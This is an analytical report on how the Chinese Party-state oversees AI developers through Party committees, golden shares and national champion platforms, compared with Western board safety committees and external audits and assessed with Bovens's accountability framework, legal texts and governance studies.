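# Party committees, golden shares and national champion platforms as oversight of Chinese AI firms, compared with safety committees and external audits in Western labs

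## Oversight, accountability and the structure of Chinese AI firms

The Chinese Communist Party and the state have three main channels of influence over the country's AI companies. The Party sets up organisations among a company's staff, and in large firms a Party committee oversees them. State funds buy golden shares, stakes of about 1% with special rights such as a board seat or a veto. The science ministry picks companies to lead particular fields of AI and assigns each a "national open innovation platform", or national champion platform.

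Some Western AI labs instead have a board safety committee, a group of directors who review safety decisions and in some cases can delay a release. Some also submit to external audits, in which outsiders assess the lab's models or safety practices against stated criteria.

Oversight, in the broad sense, means that someone other than a company's managers watches its conduct and has some way to influence it. This covers Party secretaries, company directors and hired auditors, but they do different jobs, so comparing them requires a narrower definition.

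### What accountability means

The standard account of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by the Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens. He treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A relation must have all of these parts to count as accountability.

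Scholars disagree about the last part. Some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens holds that an actor who risks nothing is only handing over information, though he requires only that a penalty be possible, not that it be imposed. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because the result may be a fine, a minister's resignation, a career ended by bad publicity, or a veto of the decision. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office can expose waste and leave it to parliament to act. Similarly, an outside assessor's report on an AI model could have force if a regulator or a board will act on it.

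This definition excludes several things that people often call accountability, including transparency and consultation. A lab that posts a long safety document on its website has informed the public, but no particular forum can make it answer a follow-up question. Consultation is excluded because Bovens takes accountability to be retrospective: the actor accounts for what it has done. The definition is therefore hard to apply to a body that takes part in a company's decisions beforehand, as a Party committee or a board committee may. A body that can block a decision can impose consequences, because a veto counts as one. But a body that helped to shape the decision is partly judging its own work, and Bovens concedes that the line between the two roles is thin in practice.

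The duty to explain can also be informal or self-imposed, as in his example of the voluntary audit. A company that volunteers for audits may be free to end them.

Bovens wrote about European public bodies, so applying his definition to private companies stretches it a little. The overseers also have power of their own, so the definition has to be applied to them as well. A Party committee may be the forum before which managers explain themselves and also an actor that must explain itself to the Party office above it. Bovens traces the word "accountability" to 1085, when William I made England's landholders render a count of what they owned. The ruler was then holding his subjects to account, whereas the word now usually means citizens holding their rulers to account. A channel can work well for rulers overseeing their subjects while giving citizens hardly any means of overseeing their rulers.

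### Eight questions for every channel

Each part of the definition gives a question to answer about a Party committee, a golden share, a national champion platform, a board safety committee or an external audit.

1. Who does the channel answer to? Consequences often come from a body further up, so a finding may lead nowhere if nobody up there cares about it.
2. How independent is it of the company's management? Actor and forum have to be two parties. Where the chief executive leads the body that reviews his decisions, there is only one.
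3. What can it see? The duty to inform may extend to model weights, internal test results and the minutes of meetings, or only to what managers choose to present.
4. What can it stop? This is the veto, and it matters more for AI than for most products, since a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it.
5. What must it publish? Publication does not amount to accountability, but outsiders who know nothing have nothing to ask about.
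6. Who can contest it? The company may have a right of appeal. Employees, users or courts may have one too, or may have no route at all.
7. What sanctions back it? These range from a fine or the loss of a licence to dismissal, a drop in the share price or an awkward conversation.
8. Which harms does it cover? Bovens notes that the conduct at issue can be anything from budgets to legal fairness to a politician's sex life. A forum with every power on this list may use it on one kind of conduct and ignore the rest. An official who can take a chatbot offline over a political answer need not have any view on whether the same model helps people to make weapons.

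### The Party above the state

Accountability in China runs through two parallel hierarchies, the state and the Communist Party. The premier heads the state's cabinet, the State Council, which oversees the ministries. The Party is led formally by its Central Committee and in practice by the small group around the general secretary, Xi Jinping. The Party sets policy and chooses officials, and state bodies turn the policy into regulations and enforce them.

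The link between the Party and the government is often a Party commission, which brings ministers and Party leaders together under a Party chair. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), a study from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, lists Xi as chair of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission in 2018 and Li Keqiang, then premier, as a vice chair. The head of the government thus ranked below the head of the Party on a body that steers government policy.

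Science policy has moved the same way. Reforms in March 2023 created a Central Science and Technology Commission under the Party and placed its office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology, according to Asia Society's guide *Technology* (2024). In Asia Society's judgement, this significantly weakened the State Council's role. The same ministry assigns national champion platforms.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, data and AI services open to the public, belongs to both the Party and state hierarchies. Its Party name is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and in a 2018 notice the State Council described the two as one institution with two nameplates. The Asia Society describes the CAC as working under both the Central Committee and the State Council. DigiChina interprets the 2018 notice more strictly, as placing the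 CAC outside the State Council system and under the Central Committee, even though laws give it the powers of a state regulator. Either way, the Party side comes first. In 2022 the CAC's own website introduced its director, Zhuang Rongwen, as a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department before mentioning the CAC, and the State Council appointed the agency's leaders only after their Party posts were announced.

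Outsiders cannot be sure who chairs the commission above it. The Asia Society reports that Xi handed the chair to his close ally Cai Qi in 2023, while CLAWS (2026), an Indian think tank on land warfare, still names Xi as chair. DigiChina found no public report of the commission meeting.

This double identity affects several of the eight questions, most of all publication. Chinese law requires administrative agencies to publish much information about themselves. But the CAC does not publish its budget, its internal structure or the required annual report on open government, though the industry ministry, a regulator of similar rank, does publish its budget. In 2018 the Supreme People's Court held that information from Party organisations is generally Party business and falls outside the disclosure rules.

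The best-known example is DiDi, a ride-hailing platform rather than an AI developer. In July 2021, two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion in a New York share sale, the CAC opened a security review of the company, stopped it from registering new users and then ordered Chinese app stores to remove its apps. The rules at the time did not require Chinese approval for the sale. About a week later, the CAC published draft rules that would require a review. The review of DiDi lasted more than a year, although the legal limit for contested cases was three and a half months, and ended in a $1.2 billion fine. The CAC published a short statement and a question-and-answer text but withheld the decision itself, citing national security. It had opened reviews of two other companies soon after DiDi's, and apparently ended them without an announcement.

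DiDi faced a forum with sweeping power to investigate, stop and punish its conduct. It is much less clear what the company could have contested, because the CAC's published appeal procedures cover online content and may not extend to a case like this one. The CAC also gave the public almost no account of its reasons. Besides regulating companies, it controls a fund that holds golden shares in ByteDance and the social network Weibo.

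### The main developers in late 2026

Chinese AI developers fall into three broad groups. The difference between private and state-owned firms matters most for the Party's role, because the rules give Party committees far more authority in state-controlled companies.

The internet platforms are private-sector firms with large older businesses and enough money to train their own models. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is listed in New York and Hong Kong, and Tencent is listed in Hong Kong. Baidu has its primary listing on Nasdaq and a secondary one in Hong Kong, which it plans to upgrade to a primary listing, according to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026). ByteDance, the company behind the video app Douyin and the chatbot Doubao, is unlisted.

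The start-ups work almost entirely on AI. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax followed a day later. By the end of May both were preparing a second listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, according to 虎嗅网's *智谱与MiniMax港股上市后回归A股，中国大模型双雄会师科创板* (2026). Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong and is aiming for early 2027, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026).

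DeepSeek is still private. It took outside money for the first time in June 2026, and by October it had completed a further $15 billion round, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). It aims to list on the STAR Market, perhaps as early as the second quarter of 2027.

The state-owned developers are mainly the telecommunications carriers. China Mobile and China Telecom both train their own large models and are listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai. They attract less attention abroad than the start-ups. China Mobile was also among the investors who put more than $2 billion into the start-up Moonshot in May 2026, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). A private start-up can therefore have the state among its owners without a golden share.

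A listing also affects how much outsiders can find out about a firm. Zhipu has to publish accounts and name its large shareholders, but ByteDance and DeepSeek do not. Most research on Chinese corporate governance therefore uses the filings of listed companies and reveals little about firms that file nothing.

### Offshore parents and operating subsidiaries

A Chinese technology company is often two or more legal entities under one name. Moonshot is a simple case. Yang Zhilin founded it in 2023, and its researchers and main business are in mainland China. But its early foreign investors put their dollars into an offshore parent, a holding company in the Cayman Islands. The parent controlled a mainland operating subsidiary, which employs the staff and runs the service.

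Founders like this arrangement, which lawyers call a red-chip structure, because it lets them take foreign capital and list abroad under looser rules. The parent may control the subsidiary through shares or contracts. Contracts are common in internet businesses, where Chinese law limits foreign ownership.

The split between the offshore parent and the mainland company determines where an overseer sits. A Party organisation consists of Party members on the mainland company's staff. The state's 1% stake in ByteDance is in a Beijing subsidiary, so the state has a director there but none at the Cayman parent. That seat gives the state a say over the Chinese service and its content. The parent's directors, whom the investors choose, decide on the group's strategy and foreign business.

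The authorities are now closing this gap for younger firms. Since March 2023, companies with an offshore parent have needed approval from the China Securities Regulatory Commission to list abroad. In November 2026 the commission told law firms that any such company founded after March 2023 must move its legal home to China before listing abroad, according to *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. By then the commission had approved only six red-chip listings in Hong Kong that year. StepFun, another AI start-up, has been moving its legal home to the mainland.

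Moonshot's own restructuring has dragged on. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* describes the filing as coming after an overhaul to unwind the overseas holding company. But in a mid-November account, 钛媒体's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026), the main steps are still ahead. Moonshot plans to close the Cayman company, buy back the early investors' shares and have them reinvest the money in the mainland company. Once that is done, private investors, any state shareholder and any Party organisation will all be in the same company. A state investor with a board seat there would have a vote on the strategy of the whole group.

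### The comparison

The comparison covers three Chinese channels (Party committees, golden shares and national champion platforms) and two Western ones (board safety committees and external audits), with the same eight questions for each. The Chinese channels are backed by the power of the Party-state, but it is uncertain whether anyone uses that power to address the dangers of frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Western labs and their assessors set up their arrangements with those dangers in mind, but a committee or an auditor may not be able to make a lab do something it doesn't want to do.

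There is also much less evidence about AI developers than about other Chinese companies. Studies of Party committees mostly cover listed companies in general, and the best-documented golden shares are in internet platforms. A finding about a listed steelmaker, for example, shows what a Party committee can do in a Chinese company, but is only a rough guide to what one does inside Zhipu.

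## How a Party committee works inside a technology firm

The Communist Party can have an organisation in a company with at least three Party members on its staff, even without shares in the company or a contract with it. The organisation grows with the workforce, from a single branch to a Party committee with dozens of branches under it. Its leader, the Party secretary, is often one of the company's managers.

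### The legal basis

Article 30 of the Party constitution calls for a Party organisation in any enterprise with three or more full Party members (official English text, China Daily, 2023). Article 18 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2023), in force since July 2024, requires companies to have Party organisations as the Party constitution prescribes and to provide the "necessary conditions" for their activities. This legal duty predates the law's 2023 revision and applies to both private and state-owned firms.

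Article 2 limits the law to companies established within China, so an offshore parent in the Cayman Islands has no such duty.

Article 18 does not list the necessary conditions or set a penalty for withholding them. In practice they mean meeting rooms, working time and money. A 2014 notice from the finance and tax authorities and the Party's Organisation Department, which manages Party personnel, cites this clause and lets private firms treat Party work as a management expense. They can deduct the cost from taxable profit, up to 1% of annual payroll. Article 18 does not give the Party organisation a vote, a board seat or a right to see documents.

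Under the Party constitution, a Party organisation's role depends on who owns the firm. In state-owned firms, the Party leadership is to "discuss and decide on major issues". In private firms, Article 33 tasks the Party organisation with carrying out Party policy, "guid[ing] and oversee[ing]" the firm's compliance with state law, leading the trade union and the Communist Youth League, keeping the staff united and helping the business to develop. A Party committee in a private firm therefore has a mandate to oversee legal compliance but no decision-making power.

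A Party organisation can influence a company indirectly through the company's trade union. Article 17 of the Company Law requires a company to ask for its union's opinion before it restructures, dissolves or decides other major matters. A Party organisation that leads the union can influence that opinion, but the company does not have to follow it.

The main policy on Party building in private firms is a set of trial opinions that the General Office of the Party's Central Committee issued in May 2012. Aifang Ma's *“Informal Regulation” of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building* (2024) describes how the opinions renewed the aim of having a Party organisation in every private firm and let local Party bodies send advisers to firms without one. Such firms could start with a trade union or a Youth League branch. The opinions proposed consultation and suggested that firms invite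 the Party secretary to important meetings, but they gave Party organisations no power over daily management.

A secretary who depends on an invitation is in a weak position, and the Party later asked for more. The CCP Central Committee's *Opinions on Strengthening the United Front Work of the Private Economy*, issued in September 2020, told the Party's United Front departments, which deal with groups outside the Party, to "guide" private firms to improve their corporate governance. But the document gave the Party no formal power over a private board.

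### From a branch to a committee

Under Article 13 of the Party constitution, a company cannot form or dissolve a Party organisation without a decision from a higher Party body. In Ma's account, a firm with 3 to 50 Party members forms a branch, one with 50 to 100 forms a general branch, and one with more than 100 forms a Party committee. A higher body can approve a committee in a firm with fewer members if it thinks the firm needs one. A large firm usually has one company-level committee, though groups with many subsidiaries may have several.

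Firms with fewer than three Party members can share a branch. In 2020, six members from five internet companies in an industrial park in Dezhou, Shandong province, formed a joint branch. Local Party bodies are likely to press for a shared branch when a small firm publishes content or matters to the local economy.

Conversely, some firms have the required three Party members but no branch. Ma gives the examples of a firm with nobody suited to be secretary and one whose employees have not moved their membership from their last workplace. The authorities have seldom punished such firms, particularly those too minor to attract attention. Meeting the threshold thus gives the local Party a reason to approach a firm, but does not guarantee that a Party organisation exists there.

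The branches do most of the everyday work. They hold meetings, organise the study of leaders' speeches and recruit new members. Every Party member has to belong to a branch, so a chief executive who is a member should attend meetings alongside junior staff.

Firms have their own reasons to take part. Ma divides them into those that want to show loyalty, those that a local Party body has approached, and those under "imagined pressure", which fear that having no Party organisation would look suspicious. Taking part also brings commercial benefits, such as easier access to bank loans. Party bodies recommend entrepreneurs for seats in the people's congresses and the advisory political conferences, where they can meet officials and propose policies. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the security software company 360, belongs to one of China's minor parties rather than the Communist Party. His company has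 had a Party organisation since 2011, and he joined the national advisory conference in 2018. In 2022 he proposed digital security services for cities, a market in which 360 was well placed.

### The Party secretary

Formally, members elect their secretary for a term of three to five years, subject to approval by a higher Party body. The higher body can also choose the secretary directly, because the Party constitution allows it to transfer or designate the leaders of a lower organisation when it "deems necessary". The Organisation Department's first document on private firms, issued in 2000, let higher bodies send in a secretary if the conditions for an election were "not ready", without defining those conditions.

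The Party secretary is usually someone already in management. Ma quotes a 2021 newspaper report on 722 internet firms that the cyberspace administrations had listed as important. In 76.7% of them, a senior manager was also the Party secretary.

That overlap affects the committee's independence. A secretary from the lower ranks sees little of what the company does and has no power to stop it, and the Financial Times reported in 2020 that managers easily sidestep such people. A vice president who serves as secretary already attends the important meetings, but receives a salary, and often shares, from the company that the Party organisation is supposed to oversee.

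Many managers who take Party posts come from departments that deal with officials or staff. *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector* (Johnson 2023), a Hoover Institution essay, describes several at Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba. The deputy secretary of Ant's Party committee had been its deputy chief executive for government affairs. Alibaba's head of public affairs was deputy secretary of Ant's Beijing committee, and Ant's chief compliance officer led a Party branch. Johnson concludes that government affairs, compliance and human resources are the common duties of Party committees in technology firms. At Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, the Party committee is also the ethics and compliance committee.

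A human resources manager knows who is up for promotion, and a government affairs manager knows what officials want, but neither usually decides what the company builds. Their presence is consistent with a committee that handles personnel and relations with the state, and is little evidence that the committee controls engineering.

### Reporting lines outside the company

Each company's Party organisation answers to a Party body outside the company. Under Article 10 of the Party constitution, lower organisations report on their work to higher ones and ask them for instructions. A lower organisation that disagrees with an instruction can ask for a change. If the higher body insists, the lower one must comply and not disagree publicly.

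These instructions bind the secretary and the members, but not the company. A member who disobeys risks one of five penalties: a warning, a severe warning, removal from a Party post, probation or expulsion. Members can appeal within the Party. They may also leave it at any time, though few ambitious people in China would think that wise. Unlike a regulator's fine on a company, these penalties apply to individual members, so a chief executive who never joined the Party faces none of them.

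For internet companies, the Party body above the company's own committee is often close to the content regulator. Ma describes how local cyberspace administrations lead Internet Sector Party Committees, which promote and supervise Party building in private internet firms. The earliest she found was in Shenzhen and dates from April 2018. By 2020 Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou and Xiamen had them too. She found nothing like them in other industries, such as textiles or cars. The same official typically heads the internet committee and the local cyberspace administration, and is also a deputy director of the local propaganda department. A company's Party secretary may therefore report to the official who can penalise the company for what its users post.

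A parallel reporting line ran through the Organisation Department's local offices, which oversaw committees for private firms and social organisations. In March 2023, the Party's reform plan created a Central Social Work Department, which guides Party building in private and mixed-ownership firms, alongside unrelated tasks such as volunteer work and citizens' petitions. Provincial, city and county Party committees set up their own social work departments, which took over the local committees for private firms from the organisation departments. Ma's chart shows the reporting lines before this change.

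Regional guidance on the website of the justice bureau in Yinchuan, a city in north-west China, gives an idea of what supervision involves. The document, *关于实施“五强五促”行动加强非公有制企业和社会组织党建工作的指导意见*, predates the 2023 reform. It requires supervising committees to draw up a plan at the start of each year, meet at least once a quarter and assess Party work at the end of the year. Party organisations inside firms must promptly pass on and carry out their superiors' resolutions, instructions and tasks. If a larger firm qualifies for a Party organisation but has none, the leading officials must look into it themselves. These officials also have to account for how many Party organisations exist and how active they are. Supervisors with these targets have reason to count meetings but little reason to ask about a company's products.

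### Informal regulation

Ma calls this system "informal regulation". In formal regulation, a state agency publishes rules and enforces them through set procedures, and a company can object, at least in theory, if the agency breaks them. In Party building, Party bodies deal with the company directly, under rules that are loose and partly unwritten. For example, local authorities created the Internet Sector Party Committees without issuing any written document or consulting the firms.

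Ma sees this as useful to the Party because it lets local Party bodies influence matters they could not reach through formal regulation, such as appointments inside a private firm. It also protects them, since according to her no Party institution in charge of Party building has ever faced a legal challenge. By Bovens's definition of accountability, a company may have to answer to the Party through this channel, but it has no forum in which to hold the Party accountable.

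Ma's argument is about private internet firms, and she checked it against the 100 largest Chinese internet companies of 2020. She searched their websites and news reports for the year each set up its first Party organisation. This method shows which firms, and which kinds of firms, have Party organisations, but not what the organisations do, so she relies on examples for that.

Weibo set up a Party committee in 2015 under pressure from Party institutions in Beijing, and placed Party members in content moderation jobs. The Party expected members to remove harmful posts more eagerly than other staff. Yuewen, an online reading platform, formed a Party organisation seven months after the company started in 2015. One priority was to recruit Yuewen's co-founder and chief editor, who was not a Party member when the company started.

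Her evidence on promotions is weaker. Party organisations can recommend members for management jobs, and she cites 37 Interactive Entertainment, a games company where 46% of senior managers were members. But the share could also be that high because the company promoted good managers who happened to be members, or because the Party recruited them after their promotion, as it did at Yuewen.

### State-owned firms, where the Party committee goes first

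Party regulations from 2019 require state-owned firms to take major business matters to the Party committee for discussion before the board or the managers decide. These matters cover strategy, large investments, restructuring, important company rules, and major issues of workplace safety, social stability and employees' rights. The chair of the board is normally also the Party secretary.

Beck and Brødsgaard (2022), in *Corporate Governance with Chinese Characteristics*, studied how Party committees work inside state-owned firms, using official documents, interviews and a case study of one large group owned by the central government. The committees exert influence mainly through two practices. Under "bidirectional entry" and "cross appointment", Party committee members take seats on the board and in management, while directors and managers who are Party members join the committee. Under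 "three majors, one big", the committee considers major decisions, major appointments, major projects and the use of large sums of money. Beck and Brødsgaard found that the Party had come to dominate decision-making and appointments. Their finding concerns state-owned firms in general, not AI developers in particular.

The committee settles its view before the board meets, which gives it something close to a veto. Its members then attend the board meeting as directors, and the Party constitution requires individual members to defer to their organisation. Directors who argued in the committee against a project it approved are therefore hardly free to vote against that project on the board.

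The Company Law that took effect in July 2024 put the committee's role in state-owned firms into company legislation for the first time. Article 170 gives the Party organisation in a state-invested company a "leading role" and requires it to "study and discuss" significant matters of operation and management, and to support the company's own bodies in exercising their legal powers. The Party constitution uses the stronger phrase "discuss and decide". State law therefore still leaves the final decision to the board, though Party rules lean towards giving it to the committee.

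Article 168 defines state-invested companies as those that the state owns outright or controls. This covers the carriers China Mobile and China Telecom, which have their own large models. China Mobile's purchase of some Moonshot shares does not make Moonshot a state-invested company, nor does a 1% state stake make ByteDance one. The Party organisations at those two firms remain under the lighter rules for private companies.

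### Alibaba and Ant

Among companies that now build leading AI models, Alibaba has the best-documented Party organisation. It set up a Party branch in 2000, a year after its founding, and later upgraded it to a committee. Johnson found a photograph of its internal Party organisation chart, which someone had posted online in October 2018 after a national meeting on Party building in internet companies. The chart runs from the group down into subsidiaries, including the shopping site Taobao and Alibaba Cloud, the division that first developed the Qwen models.

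Even basic numbers, such as how many Party members work at Alibaba, are uncertain. Ma cites 3,300 for 2018. Johnson cites 7,000 for the same year, in more than 200 branches and three committees, from an essay by the company's Party secretary. A later count on the website of an internet industry federation was above 16,000.

The Party hierarchy does not follow the corporate one. Alibaba (Beijing) Software Services is a subsidiary of the Hangzhou group, but its Party committee is under the Party work committee for the Zhongguancun technology district in Chaoyang, Beijing. According to Johnson, that local body controls appointments to the subsidiary's Party leadership, its disciplinary work and its evaluation. Johnson acknowledges that the practical effect is hard to determine. The arrangement does show that Alibaba's Party secretary in Hangzhou does not necessarily command all of the company's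 Party organisations. Ant has its own committee, which Alibaba's secretary described as "parallel" to Alibaba's.

That secretary, Shao Xiaofeng, is central to Johnson's case. Shao led a criminal investigation brigade in the Hangzhou police before he joined Alibaba in 2005 as head of cybersecurity. He became special assistant to Jack Ma, the founder, then ran the payment service Alipay, and became the group's secretary general in 2010. In early 2018 he wrote about the job in a magazine that the General Office of the Central Committee publishes. He said he took part "wherever needed" and convened the Alibaba Partnership, the group of senior managers who nominate most of the board. He also wrote that Party members held most key management positions and that the company had to keep its business in line with national policy.

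Johnson concludes from this that real control of strategy at Alibaba may have passed from Jack Ma to the Party committee, and he calls the company effectively state-controlled. This goes further than his evidence. The essay is Shao's account of his own importance, written for a Party readership that wanted to hear it, and Johnson concedes that Shao may have exaggerated. Most of Shao's power could also have come from his other roles as an early executive, a partner and the founder's close aide, and he would have attended the same meetings without the Party title. The essay does establish that the Party secretary belonged to the inner circle of management and knew what the managers knew.

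### Influence or liaison

Party committees may have real influence through appointments and information, or they may be liaison offices that run study sessions and volunteer days and keep officials happy.

A Party committee can influence a firm without outvoting anyone. Members in moderation teams or management can carry the Party's preferences into daily decisions. Secretaries report upward, so a local Party body may hear about a grievance, a planned investment or a content problem before any regulator opens a case. According to Ma, Party organisations let the Party monitor content moderation, editorial hiring and investment plans, among other things. Companies also adjust in advance to what they think the Party wants, which leaves no record. If they do this often, the lack of visible conflict is not evidence that the committees are weak.

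The liaison reading draws on how the posts are filled and on older reporting. The journalist Richard McGregor, whose 2010 book Ma cites, found Party organisations in private firms settling staff complaints and offering moral guidance. When a senior manager was also the Party secretary, business usually came first and Party work meant repeating leaders' speeches. McGregor also described these organisations as a "sleeper cell" for use in a crisis, so even a quiet one may have a purpose. Ma argues that their power has grown since Xi Jinping took office in 2012. Her own results suggest that firms join in largely for commercial benefits. Those benefits have limits, since Alibaba's long record of Party building did not stop regulators from halting Ant's share sale in 2020.

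The two readings disagree about what happens when the Party and the managers want different things. A case in which a Party committee in a private technology firm tried to block a decision that managers wanted would settle this, whether or not it succeeded, but neither Weibo nor Alibaba provides one. The documented influence is over people and content, mostly at internet platforms, and the liaison reading seems to understate it. There is little evidence of control over strategy or research. Both readings can also be true of the same committee at different times, since a secretary who spends most years organising lectures still has a reporting line that the Party can use.

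### Party organisations at the AI developers

Baidu's Party organization is one of the older ones among the AI developers. Ma dates its branch to 2005 and its committee to 2011, well before Baidu released a chatbot. These dates don't show whether the committee has any part in decisions about models.

The research on Alibaba, Weibo and the other platforms does not cover Party organisations at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax or the speech and language company iFlytek. It gives no membership figures, secretaries' names or descriptions of committee work for these firms. Ma's sample comes from a 2020 ranking, which predates DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

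Companies that recruit heavily from China's top universities almost certainly have the three Party members needed to meet the threshold in the Party constitution. Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, where the four start-ups have their main offices, all had Internet Sector Party Committees by 2020. Ma also found that local Party bodies push hardest at firms that are economically important or publish content for the Chinese public. A company with a popular chatbot fits both descriptions. But a small lab may have only a branch, and a branch of a few dozen researchers is very different from Alibaba's apparatus.

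Foreign revenue may also affect whether a firm has a Party organisation. One of the 13 firms where Ma found no public sign of one was Kunlun Tech, then mainly a games company and now also a developer of AI models. It earned about 70% of its revenue abroad, which Ma suggests made it less dependent on the Party and less interesting to it. The same may apply to MiniMax, which also earns most of its revenue outside China, but Ma's explanation is a guess based on one company.

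Stock market listings have so far revealed little about these committees. Ant's 2020 prospectus ran to about 750 pages and warned investors about many risks. According to Johnson, it mentioned the Communist Party only once, in an appendix, as part of the title of a document about mobile payments, although Ant had a Party committee at the time.

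## How common and how powerful Party committees are

Nearly all of China's largest private firms have a Party organisation, and most small ones do not. Estimates for private firms as a whole range from about a fifth to almost three quarters, mainly because the compilers counted different sets of firms in different years. Their power is harder to measure. Most researchers who have tried have read listed companies' charters, which set out who may decide what.

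### Coverage

| Share with a Party organisation | Year | Firms counted |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 2010 | Private firms, in the Party's own statistics |
| 73% | 2017 | Private firms with enough Party members to need one |
| 48% | 2018 | 3,973 private firms in a survey |
| 92% | 2019 | The 500 largest private firms by revenue |

In 2017 the Party's Organisation Department reported Party organisations in 1.88 million private firms. It compared that number only with the roughly 2.6 million firms that had the three Party members required to form one, and most private firms are too small to qualify. China had 15.6 million private firms in 2018, according to *Party Committees in the Private Sector* by MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's former think tank. The Organisation Department counted Party organisations in 1.59 million private firms that year, or about one in ten.

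Other high estimates seem to use the same narrow base. Chen and Lin (2021), in *Foreign Political Interference in the Governance of Listed Companies*, cite 67.8% of 2.73 million private firms for the end of 2016. The base of the 2010 figure is less clear, so the jump from 21% to 73% may overstate the growth. Still, the number of firms with a Party organisation grew more than tenfold between 2003 and 2018, despite a drop of about 15% in 2018. The drop most likely occurred because the Party merged weak branches into joint ones covering several firms.

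The survey figure comes from the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, the Party-led association for private business. The share of surveyed firms with a Party organisation rose from 35.6% in 2012 to 48.3% in 2018. MacroPolo considers the survey more consistent than the Organisation Department's data, but the sample must lean towards larger firms, because 48% of all private firms would have been about 7.5 million, nearly five times the department's count of those with a Party organisation. Of the surveyed firms without one, 84% said they employed too few Party members.

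Coverage also varied by region and industry. In the survey, 58.7% of private firms in the north-west had a Party organisation, against 31.5% in the south. The share was 61.7% in manufacturing and 26.2% in wholesale and retail. Among the 500 largest private firms, the share has stayed at 92% to 93%. The big internet platforms are that large, so that range is the best guide to them. None of the figures covers AI developers separately.

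These figures are all counts of organisations and do not measure what the organisations do. Some are inactive, and a joint branch serving a whole office building counts towards coverage just as Alibaba's committee does.

### The ten model clauses

In 2015 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council told state-owned firms to write the Party's role into their charters. The government was bringing more private capital into these firms and wanted to keep control of them. In 2017 the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which holds the state's shares in the largest state-owned firms, announced ten model clauses. By that summer more than 180 companies had given the Party a formal role in their charters, according to a count cited by CNAS (2019), an American think tank.

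The main study of what followed is Lin and Milhaupt's *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021), which covers all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from January 2015 to December 2018. The researchers used software to search the companies' filings for Party clauses. They then checked each charter and the minutes of board and shareholder meetings by hand, and recorded which of the ten clauses each charter contained.

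By the end of 2018, 1,046 companies had amended their charters, including 87% of firms controlled by the central government, 91% of those controlled by local governments and just under 6% of private firms. The template was mandatory for state-owned firms, and Lin and Milhaupt found no statement from the period in which the government asked private firms to follow it.

The table gives the share of amending firms that adopted each clause.

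| Clause | State-owned | Private |
|---|---|---|
| **Symbolic** | | |
| Follow the Party constitution | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Set up a Party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| Fund Party activities | 90.3% | 80.0% |
| **Decision-making** | | |
| Board consults the Party committee first | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| Managers consult the Party committee first | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| **Personnel** | | |
| Party can nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
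| Set up a Party discipline committee | 75.8% | 22.1% |
| Top executives sit on the Party committee | 58.3% | 25.5% |
| Chair of the board is also Party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| Full-time deputy Party secretary | 27.4% | 3.5% |

A symbolic clause adds almost nothing to existing law. CVTE, a listed private electronics maker in Guangzhou, adopted one in 2022, four years after its Party committee began operating. The clause commits CVTE to having Party organisations, as the Party constitution prescribes, and to providing the conditions they need. Article 18 of the Company Law already requires both.

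The main decision-making clause requires the board to consult the Party committee before deciding major matters. The committee would then learn of a large investment or restructuring, and could object to it, before the directors vote. In *Response to Request for Comments*, a letter to the US securities regulator, Milhaupt and Lin (2021) argue that this requirement undermines the board's position as the company's highest decision-making body and conflicts with Chinese company law.

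On paper, a board that has consulted the Party committee can still ignore its advice. That is unlikely in a state-owned firm, where the same people sit on both bodies, as Beck and Brødsgaard described. In private firms, the owner has more say. Zeng points out in *Corporate Governance in China* that Chinese companies tend to have concentrated ownership, which lets shareholders dominate the board. The committee's objection in a private firm would then matter mainly if the controlling owner took it seriously.

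The broadest personnel clause lets the Party nominate directors and managers, who may then run the company for years. A private owner with enough votes could still reject a board nominee, but might not want to do so openly.

The percentages for private firms are shares of a small group. The clause on consulting the board appears in the charters of about 53 private firms, roughly 2% of the private firms in the sample.

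### Which firms adopted the clauses

State-owned firms had some choice over the wording of their charter amendments. A firm's board typically proposed its own version, the supervising SASAC office reviewed it, and shareholders voted on it. Amendments need a two-thirds majority, so private investors could sometimes block them. In January 2017, an amendment at state-owned Tianjin Real Estate Development failed to win that majority. SASAC then suspended amendments at firms where the state held less than two thirds of the shares. The Tianjin amendment passed almost unanimously in a second vote that May.

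Lin and Milhaupt used regressions to find which firms were most likely to amend their charters. Among state-owned firms, each extra percentage point of direct state ownership was associated with a rise of about 0.2 points in the probability of amendment, and each extra point held by the second- to tenth-largest shareholders with a fall of about the same size. Firms separated from the state by a longer chain of ownership also amended less often. State-owned firms with a second listing in Hong Kong or abroad amended as often as others, but adopted about 1.2 fewer of the ten clauses.

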